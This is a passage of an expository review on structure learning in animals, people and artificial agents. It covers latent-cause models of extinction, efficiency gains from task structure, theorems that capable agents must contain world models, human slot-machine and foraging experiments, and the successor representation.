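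If large errors create new states, small ones should revise the old state. *The computational nature of memory modification* likewise claims that new data modify an old memory if its latent cause seems to be active again, and form a new memory if no known cause predicts them well enough. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, tested this in rats by making extinction gradual. After pairing a tone with a shock of 0.8 milliamps, they halved the shock each day, to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, before presenting the tone alone. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats that had gone straight from the full shock to the tone alone.

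Weaker shocks alone did not explain the benefit, which disappeared when rats received the same shocks in a scrambled order or went directly to the weakest shock. The groups were small, usually eight rats, and the benefit sometimes appeared only after a delay or a reminder shock, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The most informative result contradicted the specific latent-state model that Kennedy and colleagues simulated. In that model, only errors about the shock can split a state, so gradual extinction should still have worked in a different box or after a three-week gap. In both cases, the gradual group instead showed more fear than the standard group. Changes in place and time evidently also contribute to a split, as they can in the broader family of latent-cause models.

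*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports a form of extinction that erases the original memory. It finds that latent-cause models do not explain this erasure, whether they assign each trial to one context or spread probability over several.

A learner can also skip inference about structure and search directly for a policy that works. Gershman and Niv describe a version that Michael Todd and colleagues proposed, in which the learner has a small memory and its actions include changing what the memory holds. It then learns from reward what to remember, just as it learns where to go. The agent that crossed a grid and needed to know whether it had passed a cue could learn to store the cue, because crossings would end better when it did. It would never represent candidate structures or their probabilities. In 2010 Gershman and Niv judged that there was little direct experimental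 evidence for this idea.

Collins and Frank simulated networks modelled on the loops between the frontal cortex and deeper structures called the basal ganglia. In each network, one loop learned from reward to select a rule, and a second learned to select an action under that rule. When a new context followed an old rule, more than 70% of the networks learned to reuse the group of units that already represented it. When the context needed a new rule, about 90% recruited an unused group. Collins and Frank's Bayesian clustering model fitted the networks' choices better than a flat model did, although the networks did not explicitly calculate probabilities. A good fit of the same model to a person's choices therefore doesn't show whether the person's brain computes anything like a posterior.

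## Why learning structure can make choice more efficient

A learner that has found the right structure can choose better than one that has not, and in small tasks we can calculate how much better. Similar calculations show how much the wrong structure worsens a learner's choices. Since 2025, several theorems have also supported the stronger claim that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a model of how its environment works.

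### Fewer values to learn

Gershman and Niv point out that actions have structure too. If each hand can make 10 movements, the two together have 100 combinations, and a learner that treats each combination as a separate action must learn 100 values. If each hand adds its own amount to the reward regardless of what the other does, the learner needs only 20. The difference grows quickly with the number of moving parts. Ten fingers with three positions each have 59,049 combinations but need only 30 values under the same assumption.

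A learner that uses the structure also learns more from each trial. Suppose it tries all 100 combinations once and the rewards are noisy. If it treats the combinations separately, it has only one noisy reward from which to estimate each value. If it instead adds a value for the left-hand movement to a value for the right-hand movement, it can use ten trials to estimate each of those values. Its estimates for the combinations then have only 19% of the error variance (the average squared error due to noise). A learner that treats the combinations separately would need about five times as many trials to match it.

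This saving depends on the total reward being the sum of the rewards for each hand's movement. Suppose each hand can push or pull, and the reward comes only when both hands do the same. A learner that tries the four combinations equally often finds that each movement is rewarded half the time, so adding the two hands' values gives every combination the same total. A learner that stores a separate value for each combination would find the two rewarded ones after trying each once.

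### Faster adjustment to a change

Knowing a task's structure also lets a learner adapt to change with less experience. Suppose one of two options pays on 90% of trials and the other on 10%, and they occasionally swap without warning. A learner that knows this only has to work out which of two hidden contexts it is in. Say it is 95% sure that option A is the better one, and then A fails to pay. An omission is nine times as likely if A has become the worse option, so each one divides the odds that A is still better by nine. Those odds start at 19 to 1, fall to about 2 to 1 after one omission, and are about 4 to 1 against after a second.

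A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has stored values of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Each time A goes unrewarded, its value falls by 10% and the value of B stays the same.

| Omissions in a row | Belief that A is still good | Context learner expects from A / B | Model-free values of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.10 |
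| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.10 |
| 20 | has moved to B | | 0.109 / 0.10 |
| 21 | has moved to B | | 0.098 / 0.10 |

The context learner switches after two omissions and the model-free learner after 21. In practice the model-free learner will often take longer, because A still gives a reward on one trial in ten. A reward that arrives when A's value has fallen almost to 0.1 raises it to 0.19, and it then takes seven more omissions to bring it below 0.1.

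Much of this gap comes from the low learning rate. With a rate of 0.7, the model-free learner would also leave A after two omissions and would do about as well as the context learner in this task. But its values would reflect only the last two or three outcomes, so it could not reliably distinguish an option that is rewarded 90% of the time from one that is rewarded 70% of the time. The context learner can remember the reward rates accurately and still switch options quickly, because it stores those rates separately from its estimate of the current context.

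In a halfway case, a learner might know that one option is good whenever the other is bad, but not that there are only two contexts. If it keeps the learning rate of 0.1 but raises the value of B each time A fails, it switches after six omissions.

### Cheaper planning

Structure can also improve computational efficiency. The maze with ten junctions had 1,024 routes, but the two branches at each junction might rejoin before the next one. A planner that recognises the next junction as the same place whichever branch it took can then compare the branches one junction at a time, examining 20 branches instead of 1,024 routes. This is abstraction, which means treating situations as one state when the difference between them does not affect what follows.

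Subgoals help in a similar way. If every route to the food passes through a doorway after the fifth junction, the planner can first find the best of 32 routes to the doorway and then the best of 32 routes beyond it, 64 in total. Many tasks have a bottleneck like this. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of errands on the web, which often depend on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. But if the doorway is only one of several ways through, choosing it as a subgoal may make the planner miss a shorter route.

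A learner can reduce the calculation further by storing long-range predictions in advance, as the successor representation does. Without a shortcut like this, a learned model mainly reduces the amount of experience the learner needs. *World Models* (2026), a survey of artificial agents, reports that learned models can substantially improve performance for each real step an agent takes.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

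The context learner's confidence in the table never exceeded 95%. A learner would have this ceiling if it assumed a swap about once every 22 trials, because a swap could always have just happened. Even in an environment where A is always the good option, this learner would switch to B after two chance omissions in a row, which occur about once in 110 trials.

The mistake loses the learner only about one reward per hundred trials in this case, because B usually gives no reward on the first try and the learner switches straight back. In a world where swaps do happen, every 22 trials on average, the same learner collects about 80 rewards per hundred trials out of a possible 90, while the slow model-free learner has barely adjusted to one swap when the next arrives. A learner unsure which world it was in would therefore do well to allow for swaps.

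Other errors do more harm. Suppose A and B both stop giving rewards, and a third option, C, gives a reward on 30% of trials, as both learners know. The context learner is certain that either A or B is good. It always expects a reward of at least 0.5 from whichever looks better, so it switches between them and never chooses C. The slow model-free learner switches from A to C after 11 omitted rewards. More evidence does not help the context learner, because neither of its two hypotheses is true. A prior that always leaves some probability for a new cause, such as the Chinese restaurant process, guards against this.

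If we count every possible world equally, no method of learning beats any other on average. This idea lies behind the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in 1997. For example, three trials that each pay or fail to pay can turn out in eight ways. Any rule for predicting the third outcome from the first two is right in four cases and wrong in four, because each pair of first outcomes can continue either way. A learner that expects runs to continue therefore does no better on average than one that expects them to end.

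Structure learning can be useful despite the theorems, because animals do not live in an even mixture of all possible worlds. But the theorems imply that a prior helps only where the world matches it. To argue that a bias towards few causes or additive rewards makes animals efficient, we need to know how often the tasks they face have that structure. Success in an experiment designed around the structure is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

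### When inference is worth its cost

Even a prior that matches the world is worth using only if the benefit justifies the effort. In resource-rational accounts, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, a strategy's value is its expected reward minus a penalty for the time and computation it uses. The best strategy by this measure can ignore structure that an ideal learner would exploit.

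For example, the rat that could tell its two kinds of day apart gained nine pellets a day. Suppose the effort of learning the difference is equivalent to losing 90 pellets. The rat needs ten days to make up that loss, so a rat that will leave the maze within a week is better off not learning the difference.

Such accounts lead to a regress, because deciding whether to think about a problem takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. Researchers usually avoid this by assuming that evolution or earlier learning has already settled on a good strategy. The accounts can also explain almost any result if researchers are free to choose how much effort they assume thinking takes. For example, they can explain why a rat ignores the structure by assuming that using it takes a lot of effort, or explain the opposite behavior by assuming it takes little. The accounts make real predictions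 only when researchers measure the effort separately, as some have tried to do in people.

### The claim that capable agents must have a world model

Some theorists hold that structure is necessary, not just useful under certain conditions. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal one.

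Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved less than the slogan suggests. Under strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby's regulator must respond to each state with a fixed action, but this could be the same action in every state. In Richens and colleagues' own Theorem 1, a world model is an approximation of the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another.

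The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the full state and never chooses at random. It receives goals such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually", which can be combined in sequence or joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

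The agent must also be competent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned or its internal workings.

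### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. We give the agent the goal "turn left now and then see the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right and then see it open more than k times". The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so apart from returning to the door and pushing it, only its first turn matters.

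| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

An optimal agent changes from right to left when k reaches 7. An observer who knows nothing about the door can raise k one step at a time until the agent changes direction, and so estimate the probability as 7/10. A less competent agent gives the observer less information. With a failure rate of 0.4, it might still turn right at k = 7, because 38% is more than six-tenths of 62%, and the observer could then estimate 8/10. More pushes allow a finer estimate. Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The first turn adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

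The proof uses only a small family of such bets for each transition, so the agent doesn't need to have mastered every possible goal. It also doesn't need to know about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, and an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the event as impossible.

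Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that depth is essential. When an agent is myopic, meaning that all its goals concern the next state, even optimal choices put no limits on what any transition probability could be. If pushing, pulling and waiting all open the door equally often, for example, any choice is optimal, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. More generally, a myopic agent needs to know which action works best but not how often it works. Many laboratory tasks, including the choice between A and B above, give their reward immediately, so good performance on them does not by itself require a model in this sense.

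Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth up to 100, the estimates were off by 0.16 on average for agents that had explored for 500 steps and by 0.03 for agents that had explored for 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the method seems to work even when the proof's competence assumption is violated. But these agents chose by planning with a learned model, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover an existing model. Whether model-free learners acquire one remains open.

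*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. It describes a way to recover an environment's dynamics from the action values of model-free agents that pursue many goals. The recovered model even supported behaviour when rewards depended on aspects of the environment unrelated to those rewarded in training. The method does not cover partially observed environments or model-free agents that don't learn action values.

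### Agents that randomise or cannot see

Two of the assumptions in Theorem 1 rule out most real agents, since few see the whole state and many vary their choices. In February 2026 Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both. For an agent that may randomise, with N attempts at the transition and a failure rate below one half, the bound becomes

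|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 as before, this gives about 0.59 for 5 attempts, 0.12 for 50 and 0.03 for 500, which correspond to the same depths of 11, 101 and 1,001. The guarantee is weaker, especially for shallow goals. The limit is one half because an agent that chose its first turn by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on every bet while revealing nothing.

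Cifuentes also found that simpler bets suffice if the agent does not randomise. At the sticky door, we could ask whether the agent would rather bet on three openings in a row or on a single failure. Three openings have a probability of 0.34 and a failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal agent bets on the openings. If we offer four openings instead, their probability is only 0.24, so it bets on the failure. We can infer from these two choices that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

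The extension to partial observability holds even for an agent that can see nothing, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it, and this strategy is as good as any. Only the first turn requires knowledge. A blind agent that turned the right way would need information about the door in its policy. It could hardly have learned this by watching the door, so a designer or evolution would have to have put it there.

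Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem depends heavily on this set-up. If goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked alike could be optimal without knowing any of the true probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. The theorem therefore does not show that an animal with limited senses must work out the hidden states of its surroundings.

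Nayebi (2026) comes closer to that question in *What Capable Agents Must Know* by asking what an agent has to remember. The theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories must bet the same way each time, so it will be wrong after one of them.

The earlier example with two contexts fits this pattern. Suppose the contexts are equally common, A is good in one and B in the other, and nothing visible distinguishes them. A learner whose memory is the same in both earns 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, an average of 0.5. That is 44% below the best possible 0.9, which is the minimum loss under Nayebi's bound. Any learner that does better must have a memory that differs between the contexts at least some of the time. The result concerns average performance and allows random choices, so it requires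 less of the agent than Theorem 1 does. It also applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. For example, if success never depends on the day of the week, good performance is no evidence that the agent keeps track of it.

### Competence that covers only part of the world

Richens and colleagues conclude from their bound that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model, provided it stays within that failure rate on deep enough goals. Lu and colleagues question whether such agents can exist. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the goal and the current state will exceed any failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. As a rough illustration, if an agent's chance of getting one step right is 99% of the best possible, its chance of success on a goal that repeats the step 100 times is only 37% of the best possible. An imperfect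 agent can therefore stay within a given failure rate only on fairly shallow goals, where the bound on its model is loose.

Lu and colleagues conclude that we should expect an agent to know some transitions accurately and not others. They devised a procedure that tests an agent on one transition at a time, and applied it to a simulated maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. The procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, for comparison, so it is a way to audit an agent in a known environment.

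A partial model fits the efficiency argument better than a complete one. An agent with limited experience gains most from learning the bottlenecks its goals depend on, and errors about much of the rest do little harm.

### What it means to contain a model

An agent can have a world model in the sense of Theorem 1 without having a model inside it that it can consult, which is what the phrase ordinarily means. Suppose a machine faces the ten bets about the sticky door, with k from 0 to 9, and has a stored answer for each, "right" for the first seven and "left" for the last three. It bets perfectly without ever predicting anything. By the theorem's standard, the ten entries contain the number 0.7 because an observer can work it out from them, just as a till that stored the total price of every possible basket would contain the price of milk.

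*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "explicit world model" only for a model that gives the agent direct access to a learned transition mechanism, so that the agent can simulate what would happen. The forum post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* places "glorified look-up tables", which follow a fixed policy loaded in advance, at the opposite end of the scale. People use "world model" loosely enough to cover both. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model, although learning a policy need not involve modelling the world explicitly.

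This difference affects efficiency when the environment changes. Suppose the hinges rust and the door now opens on only 30% of pushes. An agent that stores the probability and uses it to calculate its bets has to change one number. The machine with the table has to change four entries, along with every other stored choice that involves the door. Both satisfied the theorem before the change, but in a revaluation test only the first can adjust without more practice.

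We still have reason to expect a very general agent to store a model. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that did well on a large share of them would have to derive its answers from something more compact, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. But this argument relies on limits on memory, which are not part of Theorem 1. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

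Richens and colleagues infer an agent's model of the world by giving it one goal after another and comparing its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers agents that are not told their task and must rely on their own experience. Their knowledge of the world must therefore be in their memory, so the place to look for it is in how that memory changes with experience.

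### Whether animals meet the assumptions

A rat does not receive goals as logical expressions, and ordinary maze experiments do not measure its failure rate across a large family of such goals. Some of the other assumptions clearly fail in the wild, where an animal that falls off a cliff cannot get back to where it was, and a route that leads to berries in August leads to none in January.

The lack of a deadline is also unrealistic. If an animal discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away is worth about half of one per cent of its full value. Such an animal gains little from being good at deep goals and may resemble the myopic agents of Theorem 2 more than the patient ones of Theorem 1. A species with a few recurring needs could perhaps meet each with a separate habit.

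Richens and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their result might help explain how planning and imagination evolved. If animals had to get simple either-or decisions right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill them, they would need a world model, which could support other abilities. This explanation does not require complex social life or uncertain food supplies to have driven the change. It does depend on how varied and how deep the goals of ancestral animals were, which the theorem does not establish. Living animals are easier to study, since an experimenter can change one transition and see whether the animal also changes the other choices that depend on it.

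## Evidence that people use learned structure when they choose

*Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making* (Acuña and Schrater, 2010) tests whether people can work out if the result of one option is evidence about another, and whether they choose differently once they have. It introduces the experiment with two examples. A tennis player who serves to the left and loses the point may learn something about serving to the right if the opponent has to pick a side before each serve, because being ready on the left more often means being ready on the right less often. Someone throwing a ball at two targets learns almost nothing about the right-hand target by missing the left one.

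### Two slot machines that may be linked

In the experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines that each paid either 100 points or nothing. In the independent environment, each machine had its own fixed chance of paying. In the coupled environment, exactly one machine would have paid on any given pull, so if the chosen machine paid nothing, the other would have paid. If one machine paid 60% of the time, the other paid 40%.

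Exploration is valuable only if the machines are independent. Suppose a player knows that machine A pays on 60% of pulls, has never tried B, and has 48 pulls left. If the machines are independent and every payout rate for B is equally plausible, the first pull of B has a 50% chance of paying, so the player loses a tenth of a reward on average by trying it. But if it pays, B's expected rate rises to two-thirds. Even the crude strategy of staying with B if the first pull pays and returning to A if it doesn't earns about 1.5 more rewards on average over the 48 pulls than always playing A. If the machines are coupled, the player already knows that B pays 40% of the time, so pulling it loses a fifth of a reward on average and the player learns nothing.

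A player who does not know whether the machines are coupled or independent must learn that too, and can do so only by pulling both. Coupled machines cannot both be good, so if A and B have each paid on 8 of 10 pulls, they are probably independent. Averaging over the possible payout rates, as in the example of the tones and shocks, gives odds of about 16 to 1. If B had instead paid on 2 of its 10 pulls, the odds would be only 2.4 to 1 in favour of coupling, because the rates of two independent machines can easily add up to one by chance. The player would need five pairs of machines with results like these to bring the odds to about 80 to 1.

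Acuña and Schrater built a Bayesian agent that makes this inference as it plays. It tracks each machine's wins and losses and the probability that the machines are coupled, and it chooses the machine with the higher expected long-run reward, including the value of what it would learn. Once the probability of coupling is effectively 1, the agent pools the evidence from both machines and picks the one that looks better. If that probability instead falls to effectively 0, the agent compares the machines' Gittins indices, which combine each machine's expected payout with the benefit of learning more about it.

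### What the players chose

Sixteen volunteers each played 32 pairs of machines, 16 in each of two "game rooms". The machines were blue in one room and yellow in the other, but nobody told the players that the rooms also differed in structure. The payout rates changed with every new pair, so only the structure was worth remembering. The number of pulls per pair varied at random. The paper reports an average of 48, although its total of 33,904 choices implies an average of about 66.

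Acuña and Schrater compared their structure-learning agent with three others. Two were Bayesian agents, one of which always assumed that the machines were independent and the other that they were coupled. The third used Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and chose partly at random. The structure-learning agent predicted people's choices best, even though it had only one adjustable parameter, the initial probability it gave to coupling, which the evidence soon outweighed. The Q-learning model had five parameters that could differ from person to person.

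Late in a task, every model picks the obviously better machine, so many of the choices could not distinguish the models. When at least one model disagreed with the rest, the structure learner again predicted people's choices best in both rooms. How often people picked the better machine also varied with how strongly the agent would have believed in coupling after seeing the same rewards. This relationship was strong in the coupled room and weaker in the independent one.

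The most revealing choices were those where both fixed Bayesian agents favoured one machine and the structure learner favoured the other. These tended to come early in a room, when people had the most to gain from finding out the structure. The structure learner predicted almost all of these choices, while Q-learning predicted them worse than chance.

The Q-learning model was a weak comparison, however, because it learned only about the machine it pulled. A model-free learner that also raised B's value whenever A failed would do better in the coupled room. To match people in both rooms, it would have to learn how much to raise that value, which is close to learning the structure. Acuña and Schrater did not include such a model.

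### Apparent mistakes

Earlier studies concluded that people explore independent options badly, either giving up too soon on an uncertain option or returning to one they should have dropped. That conclusion depends on the assumption that players know the options are independent. A player who suspects that the options are coupled has less reason to try the one that looks worse, so what looks like too little exploration can be a sensible response to not knowing the structure. The structure learner predicted most of these choices in the independent room.

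The structure learner was much less successful at predicting over-exploration, in which people chose a machine that had clearly paid less even though they had little left to learn about it. It predicted these choices better than the other models did, but still poorly. In the coupled room, where exploring is pointless, a small share of choices differed from what the coupled agent would do, and the structure learner did not predict them significantly better than the independent agent did.

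A further 9.4% of the data fitted none of the models, mostly because people kept choosing the worse machine when the evidence favoured the other. Acuña and Schrater suggest that these players had limited memories or allowed for payout rates that change over time. Forgetting seems less likely, since the screen displayed each machine's total winnings, number of pulls and average payout. The experiment did not test whether players allowed for changing payout rates.

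### Carrying structure to a new problem

People who have learned a structure should learn faster when a new problem shares it. The classic demonstration used monkeys. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported giving them hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects and food under only one of them. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After a few hundred pairs they nearly always chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not they had guessed right on the first. Harlow called this ability a "learning set". In Acuña and Schrater's terms the objects were coupled, so a monkey that found nothing under one object could infer that the food was under the other.

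The monkeys might not have represented that link. They could have learned a habit of staying with an object after finding food and switching after finding none, which requires only a memory of the last trial. Tervo and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an experiment by Sam McKenzie and colleagues, in which rats learned which of two scented flower pots held a reward. The rats took twice as long to learn the first pair of scents as later pairs. They might have learned the rule of the task, or only a useful way to group what they perceived.

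Experiments on movement can separate the effects of learning structure from those of general practice. In 2009 Daniel Braun and colleagues had people steer a cursor to a target while the computer rotated the cursor's path by a randomly changing angle. No single correction could work throughout, so the only lasting thing to learn was that the disturbances were rotations. The participants later adapted faster to new rotations, had much less of the usual difficulty switching between opposite rotations, and explored mainly along the dimension of rotation.

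In *Structure Learning in a Sensorimotor Association Task* (2010), people learned which of nine buttons to press for each of nine lights, which can be paired in 362,880 ways. Some of the mappings followed a simple pattern, such as pressing the button one place to the right of the light or the button in its mirror position, and one was random. A learner who expects a shift or a reflection can tell which it is from a correct press or two, but has to learn a random mapping one light at a time. Models that learned only the individual associations could not explain how much learning one mapping helped people learn later ones, but a Bayesian model that also learned the patterns could.

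People also pool experience across contexts that share a rule, much like the student who knows that one caterer runs both cafeterias. Collins and Frank (2016) extended their earlier work on how people group contexts by rule in *Neural signature of hierarchically structured expectations predicts clustering and transfer*. Collins (2018) describes the design in the lecture slides *Structure learning and the growth of skills*. Two contexts shared one rule and a third had its own. The third came up twice as often as each of the others, so people had equal practice with both rules. When new stimuli appeared, the 34 participants needed fewer encounters per context to learn the right responses in the two contexts that shared a rule, because each answer they discovered in one also worked in the other.

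Collins and Frank then introduced a new context. For 18 people it followed the rule that two earlier contexts had shared, and for 16 it followed the other rule. The first group transferred their rule more readily. The clustering model predicts this because a rule's popularity in the model depends on how many contexts use it, not on how many trials do. A learner that relied on practice alone should have shown no difference. The groups are small, but because the prediction is unusual, the result is stronger evidence than a general improvement with practice would be.

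People can apply a learned structure before receiving any feedback. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, participants learned how a task was organised, then learned about new categories in only part of it. In the rest of the task, they were 96% accurate from the first trial. But averages like this can hide large differences between people. Szabo (2025) found that some participants picked up the abstract structure of a task, others relied on the familiarity of its surface patterns, and a third group hardly engaged with it.

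### Building structure that brings no benefit

In the studies above, finding the structure helped people earn rewards or learn faster. In *The Cost of Structure Learning* (2017), Anne Collins asked what happens when it doesn't. Participants learned the correct action for each of four visual patterns. In one condition the patterns varied on two dimensions, such as colour and shape, so people could organise their answers into rules, as in Collins and Frank's first experiment. In the other, the patterns varied on only one dimension, so they couldn't. Collins matched the two conditions for difficulty, and in both people could simply have memorised four answers.

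People built rules anyway when the patterns allowed it, and they learned more slowly as a result. Collins describes this disadvantage as major and attributes it to the effort of selecting a rule, which led to more errors when people then applied it. Choosing a rule and then an action gives a learner two chances to make a mistake, while memorising gives only one. The rules helped later, when people could generalise them, but people had no indication of this during the first phase.

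Learning structure may also impair memory. In *Spontaneous Task Structure Formation Results in a Cost to Incidental Memory*, Bejjani and Egner (2019) showed people pictures of objects inside red or blue borders that were square or circular. The border determined which of four keys to press, and the pictures were irrelevant until a surprise memory test. Across this and three related experiments, people who had organised the responses into rules remembered the pictures less well. Bejjani and Egner infer that building rules draws attention away from the stimuli, although people who build rules spontaneously may differ from the rest in other ways.

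Their method relied on people being more likely to form a rule when its responses use neighbouring fingers. *Motor Demands Constrain Cognitive Rule Structures* investigated this preference. The position of the keys is no evidence about which colours or shapes belong together, so a learner that inferred structure from the feedback alone would ignore it. The preference makes more sense if the brain also favours rules that are easy to carry out.

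### Deciding when to move on

Two 2026 studies examined foraging, in which people must decide when to leave a dwindling source of reward. In one, *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood* (Harhen, Budiono and colleagues, 2026), 252 people aged 8 to 25 dug for gems on a series of imaginary planets. Successive digs on a rich planet might yield 100, 83, 65 and 53 gems, and on a poor one 100, 18, 4 and 1. There were three types of planet, and each planet was the same type as the previous one 80% of the time, but nobody told the participants any of this.

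Someone who treats all the planets as one type will expect a rich planet to run out faster than it does, and will leave too early. Younger participants did leave sooner than adults, and the model that best described their decisions put every planet in one type, while adults distinguished between types. Harhen and colleagues had arranged the planets so that both approaches would earn about the same, so the adults, like Collins's participants, built structure that gained them little or nothing. People of all ages planned further ahead when they were more certain which type of planet they were on.

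In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool, 2026), participants collected coins on three islands and chose where to go next. A boat linked each pair of islands, but on 20% of trips it went to the third island instead. A standard foraging rule is to leave when the next harvest would fall below the average reward rate so far. People roughly followed this rule, but they also left earlier when the other two islands offered more.

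This adjustment was larger in people whose choice of boat showed planning. Suppose a boat goes off course and lands at a rich island. A model-free learner will be more inclined to take that boat again, while someone who uses the map will take the other boat, which normally goes there. Zalabak and colleagues taught participants the routes beforehand, so the experiment is evidence that people use structure when they choose, but not that they can infer it. The experiment excluded people who admitted to writing the routes down.

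### The charge of just-so stories

Many of these studies explain behaviour by comparing it with what a Bayesian learner would do. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that such explanations are often "just-so stories". A modeller decides which hypotheses the learner considers, how probable each is at the start and what counts as a good outcome, and with enough freedom in those decisions can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Bowers and Davis also complained that modellers seldom check whether a simpler, non-Bayesian account would predict the same behaviour.

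The slot machines show how this could happen. When the two fixed agents disagree, Acuña and Schrater's agent can favour either machine, depending on how strongly it believes the machines are coupled. A modeller who could choose that belief afresh for every pull could match nearly all such choices, whatever people did. Acuña and Schrater could not do this, because their agent calculated its belief from the rewards the player had actually seen and began each task with every payout rate equally plausible. Their suggestion that players allowed for changing payout rates is more open to this criticism, because they proposed it only after the original model had failed.

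Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis, also in 2012, that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of Bayesian models. They argued that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building theories, that it should be judged against rival frameworks, and that researchers can use it without claiming that people are optimal. Particular models within the framework can still be wrong. This defence is reasonable as long as researchers report models that do worse than their alternatives, and some have.

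Collins, in *Learning Structures Through Reinforcement*, describes work by Yael Niv and colleagues in which people chose among items that varied in colour, shape and texture. Only one feature, such as being a star, made a reward likely. With three possibilities on each dimension there are 27 items, so it helps to discover which dimension matters. People did so, and a model that gradually focused its attention on one dimension and learned values for its features by simple trial and error fitted their choices better than an optimal Bayesian learner did.

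The usual explanation for needless rule-building, proposed by Collins, is that people have a strong prior belief that structure helps in the long run, which outweighs its immediate disadvantage. That may be true, but so far the main evidence for the prior is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers could test it by giving people a long series of tasks in which rules never carry over from one to the next, to see whether they stop building them. The age difference that Harhen and colleagues found would fit a prior acquired through experience, but it would fit equally well if children find it harder to tell the planets apart.

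## The successor representation and how it speeds up choice

The successor representation (SR) lets a learner choose without simulating every route each time. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. Two doors onto the same corridor then have almost the same description, so a learner that finds food at the end of the corridor can value both doors at once. Places on opposite sides of a long wall have different descriptions, even if they are close together.

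### Counting future visits

The SR is a matrix, M, in which each row gives the expected discounted visits to every state from one starting state. For example, suppose the rat in the five-place maze always turns left and γ = 0.9. In the row for the hall, the entry for the hall is 1 because the rat is already there. The entry for the west room, which it reaches in one step, is 0.9, and the entry for the west box, which it reaches in two steps, is 0.9² = 0.81. The entries for the east room and the east box are zero.

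To find the value of the hall, the rat multiplies each entry by the reward in that state and adds up the results. The west box is the only state on its route that holds food, so the value is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, as before. For all states together, V = MR, where R is the list of rewards.

The general formula uses a matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities that one state follows another when the learner keeps to its policy. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps ahead, and Tᵗ gives those for t steps ahead. T⁰ is the identity matrix I, since the learner is certainly in its present state now. Adding up the discounted probabilities gives

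M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = Σ γᵗTᵗ

Everything after the first term equals γT times the whole sum, so M = I + γTM. Rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I, so M = (I − γT)⁻¹. *Reward Bases* derives the formula for value from the same series. Value is the reward now plus the discounted rewards at each later step, or R + γTR + γ²T²R + …, and factoring out R gives MR.

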